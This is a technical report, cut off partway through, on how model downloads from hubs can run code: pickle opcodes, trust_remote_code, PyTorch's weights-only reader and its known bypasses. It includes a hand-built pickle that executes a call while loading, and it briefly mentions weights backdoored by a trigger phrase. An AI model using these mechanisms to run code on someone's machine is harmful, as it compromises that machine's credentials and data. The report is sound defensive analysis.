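# Model checkpoints and remote model code as executable downloads

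## What a model download contains and what loading it does

A trained machine-learning model usually reaches its users as a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, the arrays of numbers learned in training. Smaller files describe how to arrange those numbers into a working network and how to turn text or images into input for it. Developers publish these folders as repositories on model hubs, public sites that host models much as GitHub hosts source code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, at around 2.1 million in January 2026.

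A model download can contain executable code, though most people would treat it as data. Some weight files contain instructions that run while a program reads them, and some repositories contain Python source code that the loading library imports. The *Security Policy* of PyTorch, the open-source library behind most current models, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. How far that holds for a given download depends on which files it contains and what the loader does with each of them.

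### The files in one repository

Kimi K2.7 Code is a coding model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The listing for one copy of its repository, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, shows 87 files totaling 595 GB. Nearly all of that is in 64 weight files, most of them 9.81 GB each. The weight files use safetensors, a format that stores arrays and a description of them, but no instructions. An index file records which weight file holds each array. Many other repositories instead ship a checkpoint, which here means a file of saved model weights, sometimes together with other Python objects.

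The small files have more varied functions. config.json (5.4 kB) holds architecture settings, such as the number of layers (61 for this model). The tokenizer files determine how a program splits text into tokens, the numbered units that the network takes as input. According to Hugging Face, tokenizer_config.json also records the special tokens and the maximum input length. chat_template.jinja (2.4 kB) contains the chat template, a small program in the template language Jinja that turns a conversation into input text for the model. The required format varies between models, and Hugging Face gives an example of two models that use different formats even though they derive from the same base model.

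README.md, the "model card", is written for people and contains benchmark scores, the licence and instructions for use. No loader executes it, but readers do follow its instructions. The Kimi card, for example, specifies a version of Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, that is at least 4.57.1 and below 5.0.0.

That leaves nine Python files, with names such as modeling_kimi_k25.py and tokenization_kimi.py, which total about 208 kB, or one part in three million of the download. Siddiq and colleagues explain that authors ship such code because a configuration file could fully describe the standard layers of early networks but cannot express a new attention mechanism or an unusual way of encoding word positions. Without the author's code, every user would have to write the architecture again.

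What each of these files does varies between models. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, ships no Jinja template. A contributor to the hub discussion *Add chat_template.jinja, byte-exact with apply_chat_template (transformers + llama.cpp)* points out that its prompt format is defined in a Python file, which callers can use only if they agree to run the repository's code.

### One call, step by step

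With Transformers, a user needs two lines to load a text-generating model:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("some-lab/some-model")
```

Behind the second line lies a sequence of six steps.

1. **Resolve the name to a commit.** Repositories on the hub use the version-control system Git, so each published state has a commit hash, a 40-character identifier. According to Hugging Face's *Models*, the library takes the branch "main" unless the caller names another revision. A branch moves whenever its owner publishes a change, and the same line of code may therefore fetch different files next month. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends that callers who load custom code pass a commit hash instead. A fixed hash protects against later changes, including those by an intruder who takes over the publisher's account. It is no help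 if the chosen commit was malicious to begin with.

2. **Download the files to a cache.** The library fetches the configuration first and the other files as it needs them. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* sets out the layout on disk: the cache keeps each file's content once, under a name derived from a hash, and gives every commit a folder of links to that content. Many programs share this cache, among them the model-serving programs vLLM and llama.cpp. Siddiq and colleagues count tampering with cached files among their threat scenarios, since a poisoned copy can run later even if the original repository stays clean. Saving a file does not execute it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a note from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes releases that saved one repository Python file before obtaining the user's consent but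 still withheld execution until the user agreed.

3. **Read the configuration.** The library parses config.json and looks for a field named model_type, which selects a configuration class. If the field is missing, Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* explains, the library falls back on matching patterns in the repository's name or path.

4. **Choose or import a model class.** If Transformers already includes the architecture, it can use its own class, which was on the machine before the download. If only the repository has the class, the library must import the repository's Python files, and it does so when the caller has set trust_remote_code=True (the default is False). The library's current list of built-in architectures includes kimi_k25, so the need for repository code can depend on the installed version as well as on the repository.

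5. **Build the model.** The class creates the layers in the sizes that the configuration specifies. At first these hold random numbers, or, to save memory, placeholders without any data. When the class came from the repository, this step executes the repository's code again.

6. **Fill in the weights.** The library prefers safetensors files where they exist. Otherwise it may read a checkpoint in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which a reader processes by executing a list of instructions. By default it does so with weights_only=True, PyTorch's restricted mode, which accepts arrays, simple values, dictionaries and any types the user has explicitly added.

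The call that loads the model does not use the chat template. A separate call loads the tokenizer, and the template runs only when the program formats a conversation. A test that just loads the model will not run the template. Imported Python code also runs after loading, because the model's class performs the computation each time someone uses the model.

### Where downloaded content steers execution

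Downloaded content enters this sequence through the weight-file reader, imported Python, and text that another program interprets. Templates and configuration values are both interpreted text, but they have separate rows in the table because different software acts on them.

| Route | Typical files | What acts on the content | When | What the content can do by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-file reader | Pickle checkpoints (.bin, .pt, .pth); .safetensors | Pickle's instruction interpreter; for safetensors, a parser | While filling in the weights | Pickle: call Python functions, unless the reader restricts them. Safetensors: supply arrays |
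| Imported Python | modeling_\*.py, configuration_\*.py, tokenization_\*.py | The Python interpreter | From the import onwards, including use of the model | Anything the user's account can do |
| Chat template | chat_template.jinja, or a field in tokenizer_config.json | The Jinja engine | When a program formats a conversation | Assemble text with loops and conditions |
| Configuration values | config.json | The library's own code | From reading the configuration onwards | Select classes and settings |

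The rows differ in how much each format can express. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PICKLEBALL* that loading safetensors weight files takes very few kinds of operation, while pickle permits nearly arbitrary ones. They place ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel in between because an attacker could abuse some of their operations in particular settings, though nobody had observed a real attack.

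Configuration values are usually the least risky part of a model download, but a plain string can refer to code. For example, the from_pretrained argument that selects how the model computes attention accepts built-in options such as "eager", but it also accepts the name of another hub repository that holds a kernel, a specialised routine for that computation. A caller who passes such a name adds a second repository to the load.

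Many repositories contain pickle files or custom Python. Kellas and colleagues examined the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found in March 2025 that about 44.9% contained pickle files and 21% offered their models only in pickle. The 21% figure is the better guide to what from_pretrained will execute, because the function normally skips a pickle file that has a safetensors copy beside it. Both figures are well over a year old. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs. They selected most of these by tags and file names, so the total may include some repositories whose models load without the extra files.

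### The authority of the loading process

An operating system grants permissions to a process, generally based on which user started it. It does not distinguish between code in that process that came from Transformers, from the caller or with the model. Siddiq and colleagues therefore describe repository modules as running with the same privileges as any other local Python process. On a developer's laptop, those privileges typically cover the home directory, keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials and whatever the network connection can reach, none of which has anything to do with loading a model.

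Code that runs while a model loads could read the user's Hugging Face login token, which is almost always saved on the machine. By default, from_pretrained uses this token, and the function for uploading models can use it too. If the token permits writing, an attacker could publish altered models under the victim's name to users who have good reason to trust that account.

PyTorch recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, which limits what a process can reach regardless of the code it runs. Its policy also advises publishers to distribute weights and Python code separately. A repository like Kimi's contains both, and a single call can fetch both.

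### Intended execution, bugs and misbehaving weights

Discussions of "malicious models" often conflate problems that need different remedies. Much of the code that runs when a model loads is meant to run. Pickle rebuilds Python objects by calling functions, and trust_remote_code imports an author's files. The PyTorch project says it does not regard the dangers of untrusted models as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. Security updates will not remove these dangers, so users have to choose a safer format or setting, or confine the process that loads the model.

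Bugs can also bypass the settings meant to make loading safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a bug in every Transformers release before 5.3.0. An attacker could put the name of a repository into an internal field of config.json, and an ordinary from_pretrained call would then download and run Python from that repository, whatever the value of trust_remote_code. The bug gave whoever wrote the configuration file a choice of kernel repository that the documented feature gives to the caller. Upgrading fixes it, but every version in the range given on the Kimi K2.7 card is affected. An honest Kimi repository would not exploit the bug, but a hostile model loaded later in the same environment could. Restricted readers have bugs too. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reported that a crafted checkpoint could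 corrupt memory even with weights_only=True.

Weights can also be harmful without any code running at load time. Someone could train a model to write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, and a safetensors file would store those weights like any others. The harm would come from the model's output and from whoever acts on it. Detecting it requires studying the model's behaviour or its training data. That is outside the scope of this report, which covers code that runs on the machine because of what a download contains.

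### Code that the command does not show

The command `python -c "print('hello')"` prints "hello", and a reader can see that it will. A command that loads a model with `trust_remote_code=True` prints the same word if the repository's modelling file begins with `print('hello')`, because importing a Python file executes its top-level statements, but a reader can't see this from the command. Second-order code is code that a command causes to run but does not contain. The instructions in a pickle checkpoint are also second-order code, and they are harder to notice because they are inside a binary file that looks like a container for numbers.

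Almost every command runs second-order code, because it relies on installed libraries. But those libraries were already on the machine, and an administrator can fix their versions and inspect them. Code from a hub may arrive only after someone has approved the command, and on a moving branch it may differ from what the approver looked at. Hugging Face advises enabling trust_remote_code only for repositories you trust and whose code you have read. For the Kimi repository, that means reading about 208 kB of Python, perhaps 5,000 lines, as well as the one-line command.

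If nobody will read the code, a defence needs a rule about what may run. The rule can be an allowlist, which permits only what it names, or a denylist, which blocks only what it names. For example, if a checkpoint contains a harmless call to print, a denylist of functions that start other programs lets the call through, but an allowlist of functions that rebuild arrays refuses it. Kellas and colleagues find both approaches in use for pickle files. Scanners, which inspect model files and label them safe or suspicious, use denylists, and PyTorch's weights-only loading uses an allowlist. An attack can run if the denylist omits a function it uses, but when an allowlist omits a function that a legitimate model needs, the model will not load, which gives the user a reason to switch the protection off.

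## Why a pickle checkpoint is a program

A comment in the source code of Python's pickletools module, the closest thing the format has to a manual, defines a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". This includes pickles that only rebuild a list of three numbers. A pickle's instructions can call functions, so an allowlist for pickle files has to name functions. A malicious pickle uses the same instructions as a harmless one and differs mainly in the functions it calls and the arguments it passes to them.

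### The pickle machine

The pickle machine is a small interpreter inside Python. It executes instructions, called opcodes, in order and once each, and keeps its working data in a stack and a memo. Instructions add Python objects to the top of the stack or remove them from it. The memo is a numbered store for objects that the program will need again. For example, if a list contains the same object twice, the machine builds the object once, saves it in the memo and fetches it for the second position.

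Most pickle instructions build plain values such as numbers, strings and dictionaries. Six others are enough to understand how loading a file can run code. In the table, a callable is anything Python can call, usually a function or a class, and a tuple is a fixed sequence of values.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Python code that this can run |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Reads a module name and an object name from the file, imports the module if necessary, and pushes the object onto the stack | The module's top-level statements, if nothing has imported it yet |
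| STACK_GLOBAL | Does the same with two names taken from the stack | As for GLOBAL |
| REDUCE | Takes a callable and a tuple of arguments off the stack, makes the call and pushes the return value | The callable |
| NEWOBJ | Takes a class and a tuple of arguments off the stack and pushes a new object of that class | The class's `__new__` method |
| BUILD | Takes saved state off the stack and restores it to the object underneath | The object's `__setstate__` method, if it has one |
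| STOP | Ends the program and returns the top object to the caller | None |

The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but the functions it calls can contain all of these. The pickletools comment also lists "no function calls" as one way the machine is simple, but this is true only of routines written inside the pickle itself, because REDUCE calls ordinary Python functions.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the pickle instructions that matter for security into those that import, invoke or alter. The last group is easy to overlook because it includes instructions that nearly every benign pickle needs, such as those that add an item to a list or set an entry in a dictionary. But if a pickle first imports an object that already exists in the running program, the same instructions can change that object, and the change remains after loading finishes.

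No official specification defines what each pickle instruction must do, so in practice the format is whatever the loaders accept. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) points out that the standard Python release has two loaders, one written in Python and a faster one in C, along with the pickletools disassembler, which lists a pickle's instructions without executing them.

### What `__reduce__` writes to the file

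A class can decide how Python saves its objects by defining a method named `__reduce__`. According to the documentation page for Python's *pickle* module, the method normally returns a tuple of two to six items. The first is a callable that will create the object, and the second is a tuple of arguments for it. The optional items hold further state to restore afterwards. A minimal class looks like this:

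```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))
```

When a program saves a Greeting object, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the name of the function it returns, the function's arguments and a REDUCE instruction to the file. Python calls `print` only when someone loads the file, on that person's machine.

Library authors have good reasons to use this mechanism. Kellas and colleagues sketch a machine-learning library whose array class saves only a file name and a reference to a function that reads the weights from that file. If a class does not customise its saving, modern pickles generally use NEWOBJ to create an empty object and BUILD to restore its attributes, without running the class's usual set-up code. BUILD can have effects of its own, however. For example, one class in Python's documentation has a `__setstate__` method that deliberately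 opens a text file during loading and reads forward to the line where the saved object had stopped.

A pickle stores functions and classes by name, without their code or, for a class, the class's own data. Python's developers chose this so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved with the older version. An attacker can't put a new function into the file this way but doesn't need to, because every Python installation already has functions that start other programs or execute a string as Python code. The file only has to contain the name of one of these functions and a string to pass to it.

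The rule about names restricts honest authors more than malicious ones. If a researcher saves an object of a custom class, the file loads only where the module that defines the class is available. A Greeting object loads anywhere, because its file refers to `print` and not to the Greeting class.

### Six instructions that print a word

The following program loads a pickle of 29 bytes, written by hand in the oldest version of the format, whose instructions are readable characters:

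```python
import pickle
result = pickle.loads(b"cbuiltins\nprint\n(S'hello'\ntR.")
```

The letter `c` is the code for GLOBAL, and `builtins` is the module that contains Python's basic functions. The table shows each instruction's position in the file and the stack after the instruction runs, with the top of the stack on the right.

| Byte | Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | GLOBAL 'builtins print' | the function `print` |
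| 16 | MARK | `print`, a marker |
| 17 | STRING 'hello' | `print`, a marker, `'hello'` |
| 26 | TUPLE | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| 27 | REDUCE | `None` |
| 28 | STOP | empty; the caller receives `None` |

MARK records a position on the stack, and TUPLE gathers everything above it into a tuple. REDUCE then calls `print('hello')`, which prints the word on the screen. `print` returns `None`, Python's empty value, which replaces the function and its arguments on the stack. If Python itself saves a Greeting object with current settings, the file is somewhat longer and uses STACK_GLOBAL and the memo, but loading it has the same effect.

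The pickle prints "hello" at byte 27, and the variable `result` gets its value only after byte 28. A program that loads a file and then checks whether it received a dictionary of weights is therefore too late to prevent the call. A later error doesn't undo the call either. If the last byte is missing, this pickle still prints "hello" before failing with an end-of-input error.

A pickle can run other code and still load successfully, because it can discard the value that a call returned and carry on with the instructions for an ordinary model. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, show the saved file of a small network for recognising handwritten digits before and after they added a call that lists the current directory. The altered file still contains the instructions that rebuild the network.

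Python's documentation gives an example of a pickle with the same six instructions as the table. The function it names passes a command to the operating system, which in this case only echoes a greeting. *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* disassembles a similar pickle. Inspecting an unfamiliar pickle can also execute its instructions, because the command `python -m pickle` displays a file's contents by loading it. `python -m pickletools` lists the instructions without executing them, and Python's documentation recommends it for files from untrusted sources.

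### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

A checkpoint from a current version of PyTorch is a zip archive, although its name usually ends in .pt or .pth. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2017), a technical note that the project still updates, gives the layout that the function `torch.save` has used by default since version 1.6.0:

```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl
├── byteorder
├── data/
│   ├── 0
│   ├── 1
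│   └── ...
└── version
```

The files in the data folder are storages, which hold the raw bytes of the numbers and contain no instructions. The byteorder file records the order in which the saving machine wrote the bytes of each number, and the version file holds a format number. The data.pkl file is a pickle of everything else in the saved object. The pickle machine executes only data.pkl, which is a tiny part of a large checkpoint.

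PyTorch separates the numbers from their description because several arrays can share one storage. The note's example is an array of the numbers 1 to 9 and a second array made of every other entry in the first. The archive contains the nine numbers once, and the pickle describes which of them belong to each array. After loading, a change to the second array still changes the first.

PyTorch connects the two parts with a pickle feature called a persistent ID. A program that saves an object can write an identifier in place of part of it, and the loading program must supply a method that turns the identifier back into an object. For one array, data.pkl names a PyTorch function that rebuilds arrays, gives the identifier of a storage, the array's shape and its position in the storage, and then uses REDUCE to call the function. PyTorch 1.12 uses pickle version 2 by default, which is older than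 STACK_GLOBAL, so these files refer to functions with GLOBAL.

Even a harmless checkpoint depends on REDUCE, the pickle instruction that calls a function. A loader that refused every function call would reject nearly all PyTorch checkpoints, so a restricted loader has to decide which calls to allow, as PyTorch's weights-only loading does.

The rest of data.pkl depends on what the author saved. PyTorch recommends saving only the state dict, a dictionary that maps parameter names to arrays. Loading then needs little more than the function for rebuilding arrays and an ordinary dictionary type. An author can also save the whole model object, in which case the pickle includes the names of the model's classes and restores their attributes. As an exception to the usual layout, PyTorch stores arrays from some kinds of hardware in the pickle itself, and the data folder may then be missing.

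### Why machine learning adopted pickle

Pickle was already part of Python when researchers began to exchange models, and it takes almost no effort to use. A researcher who stops a training run wants to save the weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the number of completed steps and perhaps an object with the experiment's settings. `torch.save` accepts all of this in one dictionary. JSON, a common text format for data, supports only some of Python's basic types, so by default it can't store the arrays or the settings object.

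Saving a whole object also makes the model easier for the recipient to load. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes self-contained files, which restore a model without further preparation, from files that contain only weights, which need a program to build the architecture first. An unrestricted pickle of a model assembled from PyTorch's standard layers can be self-contained, but the program loading it must call whatever functions the file specifies.

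Casey and colleagues describe joblib, common among scikit-learn users, as pickle optimised for large arrays, and dill as pickle extended to more kinds of objects, including small unnamed functions. Both inherit pickle's ability to call functions during loading. Hugging Face did not release safetensors, an alternative format, until September 2022. Another alternative, GGUF, which was designed for running language models efficiently, followed in August 2023. By then, many libraries, tutorials and published models already relied on pickle. Kellas and colleagues add that PyTorch's dominance keeps users familiar with pickle and that converting a model to another format still causes compatibility problems.

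### From safety checks to a warning

Python once tried to make pickle safer. *3.14.6 Security*, a page from the Python 2.2 manual, says that the loader would call a function only if it appeared in a registry of safe callables or had an attribute named `__safe_for_unpickling__`. The same page says it is "never a good idea" to load a pickle of doubtful origin. Yet Python's own module for web cookies tried by default to unpickle whatever a cookie contained, which a footnote calls "a huge security hole".

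Python's developers gave up on the check in January 2003. In *new features for 2.3?*, a message to the developers' mailing list, Python's creator, van Rossum (2003), called it "insane" to load pickles from an untrusted source and proposed removing the "pseudo security features". Asked whether a loader restricted to trusted classes would be safe, he replied that nobody had seriously looked for holes, and that some might be impossible to close without redesigning pickle. Three weeks later, a change to Python's source code (2003) recorded the "abandonment of any pretense" that loading untrusted pickles might be safe.

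Van Rossum and Peters (2003) gave the formal reasoning in *PEP 307*, a design document for the next version of the format. They argued that the checks gave "a false sense of security", because nobody had done the audit needed to show that they worked, and known bugs made them easy to get around. They thought it better for people to know that a format is insecure than to trust one that nobody had examined. Python 2.3 therefore replaced the checks with a warning.

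An earlier version of the Python 3 manual described the pickle module as "not intended to be secure" against malicious data. The current page states more bluntly that the module "is not secure" and tells readers to unpickle only data they trust. It also suggests signing a pickle to detect tampering. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, which helps only if that person is trustworthy.

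Python's *Security policy* takes the same position on pickle as PyTorch's does on untrusted models. It does not count documented behaviour as a vulnerability, and its examples include pickle and the built-in functions for executing Python code. This position is consistent, but it was easier to accept when most pickles passed between programs with the same owner. PyTorch's weights-only loading returns to the idea that Python abandoned, but its task is narrower. It has to recognise the functions that rebuild arrays, whereas the old check had to cover any Python object.

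### How common pickle files are

The best record of pickle's use over time comes from Kellas and colleagues, who report ten measurements from January 2023 to March 2025. They took the first seven from two existing datasets and collected the last three themselves, in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025. Across the ten measurements, the number of repositories above their threshold of 1,000 monthly downloads grew from 2,296 to 16,661.

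At the last measurement, the 44.9% of repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. Of these, 1.70 billion were from repositories that also had safetensors files. Authors who convert a model often keep the pickle copy for older software, although Transformers normally skips it. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

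Applegate and Kellas cite the same study for an increase in monthly downloads from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years. The number of repositories in the sample rose sevenfold in that period, so the growth of the hub could explain much of the fourfold rise in downloads. The figures are not evidence that authors were turning towards pickle.

Pickle use appears to be declining, based on newer figures. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. These repositories held 9,544 pickle files, about ten each. Their publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular repository had 7.2 million downloads a month.

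The two studies used different samples and methods, so the difference between 44.9% and 9.3% doesn't measure a decline. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only those created in the preceding year. Kellas and colleagues inferred the format from file extensions. Qin and colleagues also started from extensions but checked the 1,266 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, and found that 580 of them didn't need pickle. The lower figure describes what authors now publish, so a user who downloads an established model is more likely to get a pickle file than that figure suggests. Older pickle files will keep working because new versions of pickle add instructions without changing the old ones, and the pickletools comment includes a promise that old pickles will stay "readable forever".

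## Loading pickle files with a list of permitted functions

A restricted unpickler loads a pickle file and lets it import and call only the functions and classes on an allowlist. The unpickler still executes the file's instructions, but it stops with an error if one of them refers to a function or class that isn't on the list.

PyTorch's weights-only mode, selected with `torch.load(path, weights_only=True)`, works this way. PyTorch added it in version 1.13 in late 2022 but left it off by default. The original change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, permitted basic Python values, lists, tuples, dictionaries and PyTorch's own types for arrays and parameters. Warnings began in version 2.4, and the mode became the default in version 2.6, which the newsletter Weekly Project News dates to 29 January 2025. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, announced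 that the new default would break some older code and cited a recent incident in which a ByteDance intern reportedly attacked large training runs by inserting code into checkpoints.

### What the restricted reader checks

In PyTorch 2.6, *_weights_only_unpickler.py* contains a separate pickle machine that implements only some of the pickle instructions and adds checks to the risky ones.

| Instruction | What the reader does in version 2.6 |
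|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Looks up the full name in the list and takes the object from there, without importing anything |
| REDUCE | Calls the function only if it is on the list |
| NEWOBJ | Creates the object only if its class is on the list |
| BUILD | Restores state only to arrays, parameters, ordered dictionaries and objects of listed types |
| APPEND | Adds an item only if the target is a Python list |
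| SETITEM | Sets an entry without checking the type of the target |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Stops with an error, because the reader does not implement it |

The lookup imports nothing, so GLOBAL can no longer run a module's top-level statements. The separate check on REDUCE covers a callable that reaches the stack another way, for example as the return value of an earlier call.

Suppose the data.pkl file in a checkpoint is the 29-byte pickle that prints "hello". The reader finds the name `builtins.print` at byte 0 and raises an error because that name isn't in the list of permitted functions. It never gets to the REDUCE instruction at byte 27, so "hello" isn't printed.

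The default list contains PyTorch's types for arrays and their storages, thirteen functions that rebuild arrays and parameters, and a few general Python types such as ordered dictionaries, sets and complex numbers. It leaves out functions from NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, because PyTorch's developers have no control over what those functions do, according to a comment in the source code.

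Users can add functions to the list, but the reader always refuses a function if the file gives its module as sys, os, posix or nt. These modules give access to the Python interpreter and the operating system, so the denylist protects users from some of their own mistakes.

### Adding to the list

A state dict of ordinary arrays loads without additions. According to mikaylagawarecki, whole saved models, custom kinds of arrays, NumPy arrays and other objects do not. For a checkpoint that also contains an object with the experiment's settings, a user could write:

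```python
import torch
from torch.serialization import get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint, safe_globals

print(get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("model.pt"))

with safe_globals([ExperimentSettings]):
    checkpoint = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
```

The `print` line shows which functions and classes in the file are not on the list, without running the pickle. The `with` block then permits the class ExperimentSettings, which the user has already imported, for this one load. PyTorch warns that the inspection function misses types created only during loading, such as some of NumPy's number types, so a user can still get an error after adding every name it reports.

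Another function, `add_safe_globals`, adds entries to the permitted list that remain until the program clears them. PyTorch keeps these entries in a variable that the whole process shares, so if one library adds a class to load its own models, an unrelated checkpoint that the same program opens later can also use that class.

Adding a function or class to the list permits more than the use the user has in mind. A file can call any listed function with any arguments, and it can create objects of any listed class and set their state. A listed function therefore has to be harmless with arguments that an attacker chose, not only in the model that needed it.

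### The refusal message

When the reader finds an unlisted name, PyTorch shows an error message with two ways to load the file anyway. The first is to call `torch.load` again with `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can result in arbitrary code execution. The second is to keep the restriction and add the named function or class to the list. According to the message, users should do either only if they trust the source of the checkpoint.

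The name of the refused callable is the only part of the message that helps a user distinguish a legitimate model with an unusual class from a malicious one. Changing `True` to `False` takes a second, whereas responsibly adding a function to the list means reading its source code, and perhaps repeating this for several more names. A software agent that retries a failed command has the same two options.

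PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object. This is practical for people loading their own files, but with someone else's file it removes the protection from the kind of checkpoint that tends to use the most varied callables.

### The guarantee and its premises

The case for weights-only loading can be put as an argument whose conclusion is that a checkpoint cannot run code of its author's choosing. The argument needs four premises:

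1. The list is complete, meaning that a file cannot cause anything outside the list to run.
2. The listed callables are harmless in any order and with any arguments.
3. The interpreter, including the functions it calls, has no memory errors. Such an error can let a file overwrite other data in the process, which attackers can sometimes use to run code.
4. Nothing overrides the call, so the program really uses the restricted reader with a list that nobody has weakened.

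Even if all four hold, a checkpoint can still use up the machine's memory or keep it busy. PyTorch states that the mode does not protect against denial of service.

### A file type that bypassed the list

In all PyTorch versions before 2.6, the list of permitted functions did not cover every file that `torch.load` accepted. Besides ordinary checkpoints, `torch.load` accepted TorchScript files, which store a model's weights together with a program for computing its output. Zhou and Song (2025) report in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* that it accepted these files even with `weights_only=True`, and that they executed code this way. PyTorch passed TorchScript files to a different loader that did not apply the list, so the restricted reader never processed them.

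The flaw is CVE-2025-32434 in the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *PyTorch* (2025), a database record, gives 2.5.1 as the last affected version and lists no known exploitation. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw about three months before it became public in April 2025. PyTorch has since deprecated TorchScript, as it announced with version 2.10.

The finder's advisory, OSV's *PyTorch*, notes that PyTorch's documentation then described `weights_only=True` as safe, so cautious users were exposed when they followed it and used the mode specifically for files they did not trust. PyTorch added the mode's limitations to its documentation in October 2025. The current reference page, PyTorch's *torch.load*, says never to load data from an untrusted source and makes no exception for weights-only loading.

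Other tools still give the older advice. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security problems, describes `weights_only=True` as a safe alternative in its rule *B614*. According to the rule, the mode loads only arrays, but the default list also permits several other types and more than a dozen functions.

### Memory errors in the reader

Before PyTorch 2.10.0, the restricted reader itself had a serious flaw, CVE-2026-24747. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives two causes. A file could apply SETITEM to non-dictionary objects, and it could declare a different number of elements for a storage than the archive contained.

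The first cause is visible in the PyTorch 2.6 source code. The pickle reader checks that the target of APPEND is a list but has no equivalent check for SETITEM. The Python syntax that sets a dictionary entry can also write a number into an array. PyTorch manages its arrays with compiled code, where a write with inconsistent sizes can damage other memory. The list of permitted functions could not prevent this, because SETITEM is a pickle instruction and does not need to name a function.

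MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated three days after publication, that lists no exploitation. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* shows that two releases of this Linux distribution still ship vulnerable versions, 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, because Debian classes the problem as minor. Version 1.13.1 also predates the change of default, so a program that omits the `weights_only` argument gets unrestricted loading.

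PyTorch does not guarantee that it has found every such error, and it warns of a related danger after loading. A sparse array stores only its non-zero values and their positions. If a checkpoint supplies positions beyond the array's edge and the user's program builds a sparse array from them, later code may read or write the wrong memory. The newest version of PyTorch always checks the positions when a checkpoint contains a sparse array, which makes large files slower to load. This check does not cover sparse arrays that the program builds itself.

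### Libraries that switch the restriction off

Many people load models through a library that calls `torch.load` for them, and the library decides which mode to use. Flair, a library for tasks such as finding the names of people and places in text, sets `weights_only=False`. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) confirms that a crafted file could run code through Flair's loading function. HiddenLayer, a security company, wrote to Flair's developers in December 2025 and again in February 2026. It received no response and published the flaw as CVE-2026-3071 later that month. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-3071 Detail*, lists versions 0.4.1 to the latest as affected.

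Flair users see neither the setting nor a warning. Upgrading PyTorch doesn't help, because an explicit argument overrides the default. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* lists the same setting in Keras, a neural-network library, where it affected a class that wraps PyTorch models.

Kellas and colleagues explain that Flair turns off weights-only loading because its models use callables outside the default list. A user can turn it back on without changing Flair's code by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which overrides the argument in every call to `torch.load`. But when Kellas and colleagues tried weights-only loading on 18 Flair models, none loaded. To use Flair with the variable set, the user also has to work out which classes to add to the list.

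The opposite variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, removes the restriction from calls that omit the `weights_only` argument. It does not affect calls that set `weights_only=True`. Anyone who relies on the default should check the environment as well as the code.

### How many models the default list refuses

To estimate how often users encounter blocked models, Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 repositories that offered models only in pickle format. They extracted the names of the callables from each file without running it and compared them with PyTorch's default list. The download or analysis failed for 74 repositories. Among the remaining 1,426, they found 219 (15.4%) with at least one model that used a callable not on the list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

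The refused files used only 36 different callables that were not on the list, and a few from NumPy and Transformers accounted for most cases. Adding a small number of callables to the list could therefore make many of the files loadable, if those callables are safe.

The 15.4% figure may overstate how often a model's weights are unavailable, because it counts a repository if the list blocks any of its pickle files, and some repositories include pickles that users do not need. For example, Kellas and colleagues mention fine-tuned language models that come with a pickle of their training settings. But the figure is an average over all kinds of models, and refusals are normal for users of a library such as Flair.

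### PickleBall: a list for each library

Kellas and colleagues developed PickleBall, which derives a separate list of permitted callables for each library from the library's source code. A harmless pickle needs only the callables that rebuild the saved object and its parts. The program that trained and saved the model is usually unavailable, but the library's class definitions show most of what such an object can contain.

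The following simplified library has a class for models that label words:

```python
class Array:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (rebuild_array, (self.filename,))

class LabelSet:
    names: list[str]

class Tagger:
    weights: Array
    labels: LabelSet
```

PickleBall produces two lists, permitted imports and permitted invocations. It starts with a queue that contains only the model's class, here Tagger, and proceeds as follows:

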